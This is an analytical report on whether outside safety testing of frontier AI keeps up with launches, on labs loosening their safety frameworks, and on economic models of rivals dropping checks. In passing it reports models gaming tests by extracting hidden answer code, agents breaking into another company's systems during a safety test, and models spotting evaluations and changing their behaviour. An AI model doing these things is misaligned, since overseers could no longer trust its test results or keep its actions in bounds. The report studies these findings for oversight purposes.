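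Unnamed testers gave a bleaker account in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. They had days instead of weeks, and they often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Ten days of access under a cap may produce less evidence than three days without one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators accept such terms because access is voluntary and they have to keep the labs' goodwill. That gives them a reason to complain anonymously, so the missing names are less suspicious, but nobody can check how common these limits are.

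### When launches outrun testers

Whether a team can keep up depends on its testing load:

*load = launches per month × tester-weeks per review ÷ tester-weeks available per month*

Suppose a full review takes five people four weeks, or 20 tester-weeks (a tester-week is one person's work for a week), and a team of seven supplies about 30 tester-weeks a month. At 1.25 launches a month, reviews take 25 tester-weeks, or 0.83 of the team's capacity, so the team can keep up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts research on more than 30 systems in two years, an average pace close to this. OpenAI and Anthropic announced 11 models between late June and late September 2026, or about 3.5 a month. At that pace, reviews would take 70 tester-weeks a month, or 2.33 times the team's capacity.

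The team now has to shorten its reviews, let them queue or skip some. If it shortens them all equally, each model gets under nine tester-weeks, less than half of a full review. If it does only full reviews, it completes one and a half a month and the backlog grows by two models a month. After three months, six models are waiting for reviews that would take another four months, and the lab must either hold them back or release them untested by this team. If the team skips some models, probably the cheaper ones, it reviews three in every seven.

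A team can fall behind even when its average load is below 1, because launches cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic released six models in September, which would have put the example team's load for that month at 4. The formula also assumes that any tester can do any job. A biologist can't take over a cyber test, so the load can pass 1 in one field while testers in another have time to spare.

Load can also rise without extra launches. In August 2026 AISI reported that its agents had acted against real people during a cyber test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a similar pause removed a third of the example team's capacity, the team's load at the original pace would rise from 0.83 to 1.25.

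Labs don't routinely publish how many people work on each review, so outsiders can't calculate reviewers' workloads, but METR's output shows that demand is growing. METR lists three evaluations for all of 2024, and it published at least five pre-deployment summaries between June and November 2026. Some of that work must have run in parallel. METR wrote up its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23 (METR, 2026), one day after Opus 5.5 launched.

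### Testing faster, lighter or earlier

OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Automation can greatly reduce the testing needed. Evaluators usually fix the number of runs beforehand, then keep repeating tasks long after the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that instead tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies, and stops when that range is narrow enough or no longer changing. It requires more data when the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. On public benchmarks, the program cut 57–97% of planned runs without affecting the scores.

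Those savings apply only to running tests, though, and a review includes much other work. If 8 of the example's 20 tester-weeks go on running automated tests, and software saves three quarters of that time, a review still takes 14 tester-weeks, and the load at 3.5 launches a month falls from 2.33 to 1.63. To bring it down to 1, the team would have to cut each review below nine tester-weeks, which means also automating some of the red-teaming, laboratory work or interpretation of results. The tests are also getting longer. AISI reports that some now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that tests with a fixed token budget can underestimate what newer models can do.

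A lab can also argue that a small upgrade needs only a small review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that giving outsiders basic access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Opus 5.5 seems to be a small upgrade, since it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, in the biological and chemical tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

But the lab knew this because it had run the tests. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in one set of agent tests, and did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A review confined to capabilities would have missed those changes in behaviour. Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A lighter review makes sense when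 a short set of tests has first shown that little has changed since the last model the lab fully reviewed. If the lab compares each model only with the one before it, several small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has examined.

The most promising answer is to start testing earlier. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 predate its launch by 47 days, which Anthropic could have used to respond to a serious finding. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gives a different reason for outside testing during training. In a post quoted by Axios, he says that a capable, misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) will already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had just done harm during a safety test, when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

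A model tested early may change before customers get it, since further training can add abilities or weaken refusals. METR, for example, had an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. A lab could deal with this by giving evaluators several weeks with an early checkpoint and a few days with the final one, to confirm that the main results still hold. The testing window counts only from the near-final model, so it would make such a review look far too short. A forecaster who sees a window shrink should check whether outside testing began on an earlier checkpoint.

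### What a day of testing reveals

An evaluator may learn less from ten days of testing in 2026 than in 2024, because many of the tests have become too easy for the models. When most models score near the top of a benchmark, evaluators can't use it to tell which is more dangerous or how dangerous any of them is. Armadin, a company that attacks its clients' systems with AI agents to find weaknesses, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* also quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years are now saturated in months.

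Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, was asked for a version of a cyber benchmark in which models must exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

METR had the same problem with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, and said that a more confident answer would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. More time would have helped only if METR could have used it to build harder tasks.

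METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond existing models based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

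METR's main evidence on Mythos 5.1 was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran during the ten days of access. An evaluator in that position may learn more from one more internal document than from another week with the model. By November, METR was reporting that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

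Another weakness of behavioural tests is that models increasingly recognise them. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so evaluators also need to know how often suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic estimated this using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse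 as a result.

Two experiments suggest that a safety test can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they tended to cheat on, then added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially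 worse.

The findings may be compatible, because the line about agent behaviour in peralice's experiment hints at the test's purpose. If so, a lab can't correct for test recognition by discounting every good score. It has to find out what purpose the model inferred for each test, or build tests so similar to real use that the model can't reliably tell the difference. Both take time and skilled people, so a short testing window does more damage when models can recognise tests. An evaluator with five days will mostly run the tests it already has, including ones the model can identify.

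### Time to build and time to check

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs publish two figures for every new generation of model. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review, with no deadline set by the lab. The team decides the review's contents in advance, and the review must establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

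Consistent figures would clear up discrepancies like the one over o3, where OpenAI counted 15 days and METR three weeks. They would also show when building speeds up but checking does not. If a lab builds one generation in 120 days and the next in 60, and each review takes 20 days, time to check rises from a sixth of time to build to a third, even though the second review is as thorough as the first. The proposal treats that rise as a warning of pressure but does not set a ratio at which a lab loses control.

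The ratio alone is easy to misread. If the lab in the example halved the second review to ten days by dropping the difficult tests, the ratio would return to one sixth and the lab would appear to be keeping up. The contents of the review therefore have to stay fixed, or at least any changes have to be public. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect labs to manipulate both clocks, for example by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it excludes the main uncertainties. They want an independent supervisor to eventually keep the clocks, with raw logs and a record of each stage of building. Until then, a lab would keep its own clocks and publish its definitions.

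They put more weight on "review debt", the problems and uncertainties from one model generation that a lab has not adequately assessed before it trains or releases the next. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Over two months, a lab launching every three weeks could release two or three more models without knowing that the same problem affected them. Under the proposal, a lab would say in advance which findings it must resolve, or explicitly accept, before its next major step. It could publish that rule and both clocks without its rivals' agreement, but a rule that could stop a launch would put the lab at a disadvantage unless its rivals accepted one too.

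## How labs have rewritten their safety commitments

Frontier labs write their own safety rules and often revise them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023. If revisions mostly loosen the rules, review could weaken even while every lab complies with its own framework.

### Counting the changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, made the first systematic count. Zhu collected every public version of 12 AI developers' frameworks and each developer's own account of its changes. Seven of the 12 had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. The comparison covered 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the newer version.

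A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The coder compares each commitment in the older version with the newer version and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change is material, rather than just a rewording, if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who is involved, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what must follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material because it makes the commitment less binding.

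The coder then asks whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. In 2026 it replaced that promise with a rule allowing release if safeguards bring the risk down. Zhu counts this change as announced because Meta's changelog lists the switch. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It dropped the number and the dates, and told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions. That is a partial announcement, because readers learn that definitions changed but not that this one became vaguer. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for red-teaming. In 2025 it kept only a clause that leaves outside testing to its discretion.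 This change counts as silent because none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog covers it.

The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

*strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes*

Developers published an account of eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). xAI published no account of its four revisions, so they have no rate.

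| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
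| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, between two drafts, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

Zhu counts 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. (The rows above add up to 307, but the discrepancy is in the paper.) The older texts held about 536 commitments, so developers weakened, removed or relocated roughly 43% of them and left about as many unchanged. They also added 173 new ones. These don't simply offset the losses, because a lab can drop a promise to pause and add several about the format of its reports.

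On the strict reading, labs left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So when labs loosen a rule, they mention the area it covers about as often as when they tighten one, but they are less likely to make the change clear. Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write a changelog may simply care most about the new parts.

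A long explanation of a policy revision doesn't help readers much in finding what changed. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its safety policy ran to over 14,000 words and left two thirds of the changes unannounced on the strict reading. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, works much better. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found all five material changes marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

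### Why DeepMind and Meta differ

The latest DeepMind and Meta revisions are the only large ones with more changes that strengthen commitments than changes that weaken them. Zhu doesn't explain why. New legal duties are a plausible cause, since both revisions date from April 2026, after California's law took effect. But Anthropic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI also revised their frameworks in 2026, and all four mostly weakened them.

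DeepMind's starting point may explain more, because its revision seven months earlier had left more to tighten. That revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and changed a promise to update its safety arguments to a statement that it "may" do so. The counts are consistent with DeepMind partly reversing that revision, but they don't establish that it restored the same commitments. DeepMind also announced its changes selectively, clearly identifying eight of the ten strengthenings in its changelog but none of the six weakenings.

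Meta's revision was closer to a new document than an edit, with 57 additions to a text that had held 49 commitments. It strengthened 13 of the existing commitments and weakened 11. One of the weakened commitments changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Meta now asks for strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack, which is a real safeguard, but a finding of high risk no longer blocks a release by itself. That change probably matters more to the force of review than several of the strengthened commitments, though the count weights them all equally.

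### How far to trust the counts

Language models did much of the coding. Claude Fable 5.1 assisted with the first pass, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and was the only human coder, made the final decisions. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on the direction of change was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

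The direction of the changes is therefore the more reliable result. When Zhu rechecked the 249 disputed commitments, the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, and the strict rate from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Zhu also counts a change that moves in both directions as a weakening, which raises the share of weakenings. Without those 54 cases, the share is 70%. All the coders were Anthropic's models, judging Anthropic's text alongside its rivals', but they coded 56 of the 60 changes to Anthropic's own policy as weakenings, which hardly suggests favouritism.

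Even a perfect count of rewritten commitments would measure only what labs promise. A lab can weaken a rule it never followed, or never could have followed, and still test its models as before, or it can leave its policy unchanged and test less. Anthropic's latest rewrite is the best case for comparing a lab's policy with its conduct, because the company explained its reasons at length and outsiders have since seen some of what it does.

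### Anthropic's version 3.0

The original 2023 policy made if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place, and it promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply. Version 2.0 had already softened that promise in October 2024 by allowing interim measures instead. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. But up to version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed stronger security and that security wasn't ready.

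Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed this unilateral pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Third, some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

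These changes rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote in the policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it loosened the promise because it expected competitive pressure.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ a good deal at the higher thresholds. For a model that could help expert teams create weapons far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't exploit or steal it. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and share what it learns with policymakers.

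Version 3.0 also changes when a model must be fully assessed, which directly affects review before release. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 replaces that trigger with the regular risk reports and the separate analysis of significantly more capable models. The company can still test every model as thoroughly as before, but when it must do a full assessment now depends more on its own judgment.

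This change could be seen as erosion or as the removal of a promise that was never going to hold. Anthropic could have defined the missing safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but it said that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but worried that other labs would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own. Removing the promise has a downside even if it was unrealistic, because a commitment that a company can only just meet forces it to do work that a public goal may not. Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing it to build the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons.

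### Looser text, stricter conduct

Anthropic has in some respects been more cautious since the rewrite than the new text requires. In version 3.1, it stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and on November 30, 2026, it did so. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision, which came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, when a delay was especially unwelcome commercially.

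Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models, while the system card for Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold calls for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report and several security and monitoring projects, but doesn't by itself require a delay. The six-week delay therefore went beyond what the policy required, whether or not it was related to the threshold.

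Anthropic also recorded one of its non-binding goals, an automated red-teaming system due by January 2027, as complete in October 2026.

Outside reviewers give a more mixed picture. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, which is deep access by the standards of the field. But METR's companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check the company's reasoning as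 fully as METR could.

Weaker wording therefore doesn't reliably indicate weaker review, at least at Anthropic, but it does make it easier to change course. Anthropic can end a voluntary delay after six weeks, or never repeat it, without breaking any rule or announcing a revision. Under the 2023 policy, going ahead without the required safeguards would have been a visible violation. The looser wording matters most in a quarter when revenue is falling and a rival has just launched, and Anthropic hasn't yet had to decide whether to delay a release under those conditions.

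### A clause about competitors

OpenAI addressed the same worry about rivals ten months before Anthropic did, through the clause described earlier. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection, provided that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

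The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can get dangerous help from a careless lab's model, strict safeguards at other labs prevent less harm and still inconvenience honest customers. But the condition about overall risk gets easier to satisfy as the rival behaves worse.

Suppose the safeguards at three labs each stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. The first lab then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. OpenAI, the second lab, argues that determined attackers will use the first lab's model anyway, and lowers its own figure to 60, which is still more protective than the first lab's. The third lab, which has a similar clause, makes the same argument and lowers its figure to 65. Each step appears to add little risk because a model with weaker safeguards was already available. But someone who uses only OpenAI's model now succeeds 40 times in 100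 instead of 5. If the first lab repairs its safeguards the next month, OpenAI's become the weakest of the three. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective implies that it would then have to strengthen them again, but the clause sets no deadline.

The price war makes the clause's trigger more likely because several of the cheapest competitors are open-weight. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor the copies other people run, and users can often train the model to stop refusing, so an open-weight model that reached High capability would probably count as a release without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then have grounds to spend less on its own safeguards just as customers were comparing prices. It would still have to test its models, because the clause covers safeguards and not capability tests, but it would have to do less in response to a worrying result.

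OpenAI's framework also contains a less conspicuous route to the same result. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it weigh the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that a rival's conduct influenced that decision, whereas the competitor clause is explicit about what it permits and OpenAI would have to acknowledge using it.

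Other labs have since adopted related provisions. DeepMind's version 3.0, of September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when it decides on a release. Anthropic instead commits, in an appendix on competitors, to delaying development if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar commitment if *all* competitors with highly capable models have strong protections and its own fall short, so if one of those competitors lapses, the commitment no longer applies. Neither commitment covers a market where several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which fairly describes the market a price war produces.

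Labs copy good practice as well. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own capability and safeguards reports. Amodei says recruiting helps spread such practices. Whenever a recruit chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon became more interested in it. This works for practices that help a lab hire, but it offers much less protection for a safeguard that few recruits have heard of and every customer pays for.

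### Late and missing reports

Labs launched models without their safety reports several times in 2025. They can do this immediately, whereas rewriting a policy takes months.

| Launch in 2025 | Safety report | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, February 2 | February 25, after 23 days | It had completed safety tests before the first launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25 | April 16, after 22 days | The launch was "experimental" |
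| GPT-4.1, April 14 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4, July 9 | August 20, after 42 days | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. The first card was a few pages long, and outside experts complained that it left out too much for them to judge the model's safety. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was meeting them. No lab admitted to skipping the tests in any of these cases, and a late report doesn't prove that one did. But people had been using three of these models for at least three weeks before anyone outside the labs could read the results.

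The day after it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI published its current framework, in which it promises to disclose results for "major deployments" but decides for itself which deployments are major. In a footnote, it also eased the rules for distilled and fine-tuned models, a change that Zhu found was missing from the changelog. A lab that sells a growing range of cheaper models can therefore release many of them without a card and still comply with its own policy.

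The 2025 pattern has not clearly recurred among 2026 flagship models. Anthropic dated the system card for Mythos 5.2 November 9, the day the model launched. One on-time card is weak evidence about other labs, and weaker evidence about their cheaper models, which labs can more easily excuse as "experimental" or "not a frontier model."

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treated the model as High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released the model without the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that these protections apply only if a model can also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had judged this one could not. The framework can be read either way. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use without that condition, but the accompanying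 description of the risk refers to long-range autonomy.

The record of the policies themselves still has gaps. In June 2026 xAI materially changed 34 existing commitments without publishing any account of the revision. Anthropic lists four versions of the separate framework it wrote to comply with regulations, but it had withdrawn the three earlier ones by the time Zhu looked for them, so readers could not check its published descriptions of the changes against the old text.

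## Models and experiments on when rivals drop safety checks

A lab that skips part of a review gains money or time now but risks a loss later if anyone finds out. Decades before the AI industry existed, economists worked out when firms make that trade by studying sellers whose customers can't judge quality until they have paid. Newer models of this choice add a race between rivals and the possibility of a disaster that would hurt all of them.

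### Reputation and the profit at stake

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that repeat business alone will make a firm keep its promises only if its price is far enough above its recoverable costs that it would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating. A firm that earned nothing extra from its reputation would do better to cut quality, even if it lost its customers. Customers who want a reliable product therefore usually have to pay more than a perfectly competitive price.

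A formula with four quantities expresses this idea for a lab deciding whether to run a costly check. Let *g* be what the lab saves by skipping the check once, *q* the chance that someone catches it, *m* the profit per period that it then permanently loses, and *δ* the weight it puts on the future. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents to the lab today.

If someone catches the lab, it loses *m* next period, which is worth *δm* today, then *m* again in the period after, worth *δ²m*, and so on. Call the sum of these losses *L*. Everything after the first loss is the same series one period later, so *L = δm + δL*, which gives *L = δm ÷ (1 − δ)*. The lab faces that loss with probability *q*, so it keeps the check as long as:

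*g ≤ qδm ÷ (1 − δ)*

With *q* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.9 and *m* = 100 (in millions of dollars, say), the limit is 90, so a saving of 60 isn't enough for the lab to skip the check. If a price war halves *m*, the limit falls to 45 and the same saving is enough. The lab now has less to lose, even though the check costs no more and the managers are no less scrupulous. This is the most direct link between price competition and review.

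The limit is the same for a lab that plans to skip the check every time until it is caught. At this weight on the future, a lab that always runs the check and earns 100 a period is worth 1,000. A lab that skips it earns 160 a period but has a 10% chance each time of losing all later profit, so it is worth about 842. If profit falls to 50 a period with the check and 110 without it, the lab that runs the check is worth 500 and the lab that skips it about 579.

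| Change from the starting values | Largest saving the lab will resist |
|---|---|
| None (*q* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.9, *m* = 100) | 90 |
| Profit at stake halves | 45 |
| Chance of being caught halves | 45 |
| Weight on the future falls to 0.8 | 40 |
| Profit at stake halves, chance of being caught doubles | 90 |

A modest loss of patience, meaning less weight on later years, does more damage here than halving profits. A company that may run out of money before its next funding round has good reason to be less patient, so a lab under financial strain may drop checks even if its margins haven't changed. The last row is more encouraging, since better detection can fully make up for thinner profits.

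In the formula, *m* is only the profit an AI lab would lose if discovered. Lower prices don't necessarily reduce it, and outsiders know too little about the labs' actual margins to tell whether they have. *m* also varies by check, because customers care more about reliability than about catastrophic misuse. If only 5% of the profit depends on testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, the limit falls from 90 to 4.5, even if the lab is doing well.

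A price war can also shrink the saving from dropping a test, because thinner margins make an earlier launch less profitable. Suppose the saving of 60 consists of 10 in staff and compute and 50 in earlier profit. If margins halve, the saving falls to 35, which is below the new limit of 45, so the lab keeps the test. If the whole 60 is staff and compute, the saving stays at 60 and the lab drops the test. Thin margins therefore add pressure mainly to drop checks that cost a lot in staff and compute.

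Customers can't treat a high price alone as a guarantee of quality. Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* that Klein and Leffler's argument relies on buyers knowing what the product costs to make. Someone who pays $50 for a million tokens can't tell whether the lab has a large profit to protect or just expensive chips. In their own version of the argument, firms that can make good products cheaply spend money conspicuously to show that they earn a healthy margin.

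### Races for a prize

The reputation condition involves only one lab and its customers. In a race, a lab also has to consider what happens if a rival finishes first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes that model as a static game, in which each developer makes one decision and the incentive to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

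Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentive. In the model, three labs race through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one winner gets half of the value at stake as a prize, and the three labs share the other half equally. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by 2.5.

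A lab in this model will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

*racing hurdle = N × [r + κπ(N − 1) ÷ N]*

Here *N* is the number of labs (3), *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning (0.075) and *π* the prize's share of the total value (0.5). Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a lab because it gets its money earlier, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win. But the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. To be worthwhile for the lab, the delay therefore has to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, no lab gains a lead and the labs count the whole hazard, so the delay has to reduce it by only 0.25%.

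| Case | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and set *κ* to produce that share. The model therefore isn't evidence that real labs race this fast, but it shows how strong the contest would have to be if they did.

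The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends heavily on how quickly safety research pays off. Gan chose that rate to match another judgement in the same example, that a strict safety regime would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. In a second calibration, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and the common rule allows 0.72% of compute for research, which by Gan's formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the assumed 50%. The existence of a gap between racing and a common rule is fairly robust across these calibrations, but the size of the gap depends on which one is used.

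Gan's model bears only indirectly on a price war, because it has no prices and its fixed safety effort means no lab can skip a test. If leadership became less lucrative and the prize fell from half of the value at stake to a quarter, with *κ* unchanged, racing labs would cut their research share from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. So a price war that mainly hurts the leader would slow the race, even though it would give each lab less reason to protect its reputation. If lower prices cut every lab's profits by the same proportion, the prize's share of the value at stake would stay the same, and so would the pace of the race. New competitors speed up the race. The research share is 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and 95%, the model's maximum, with four or five.

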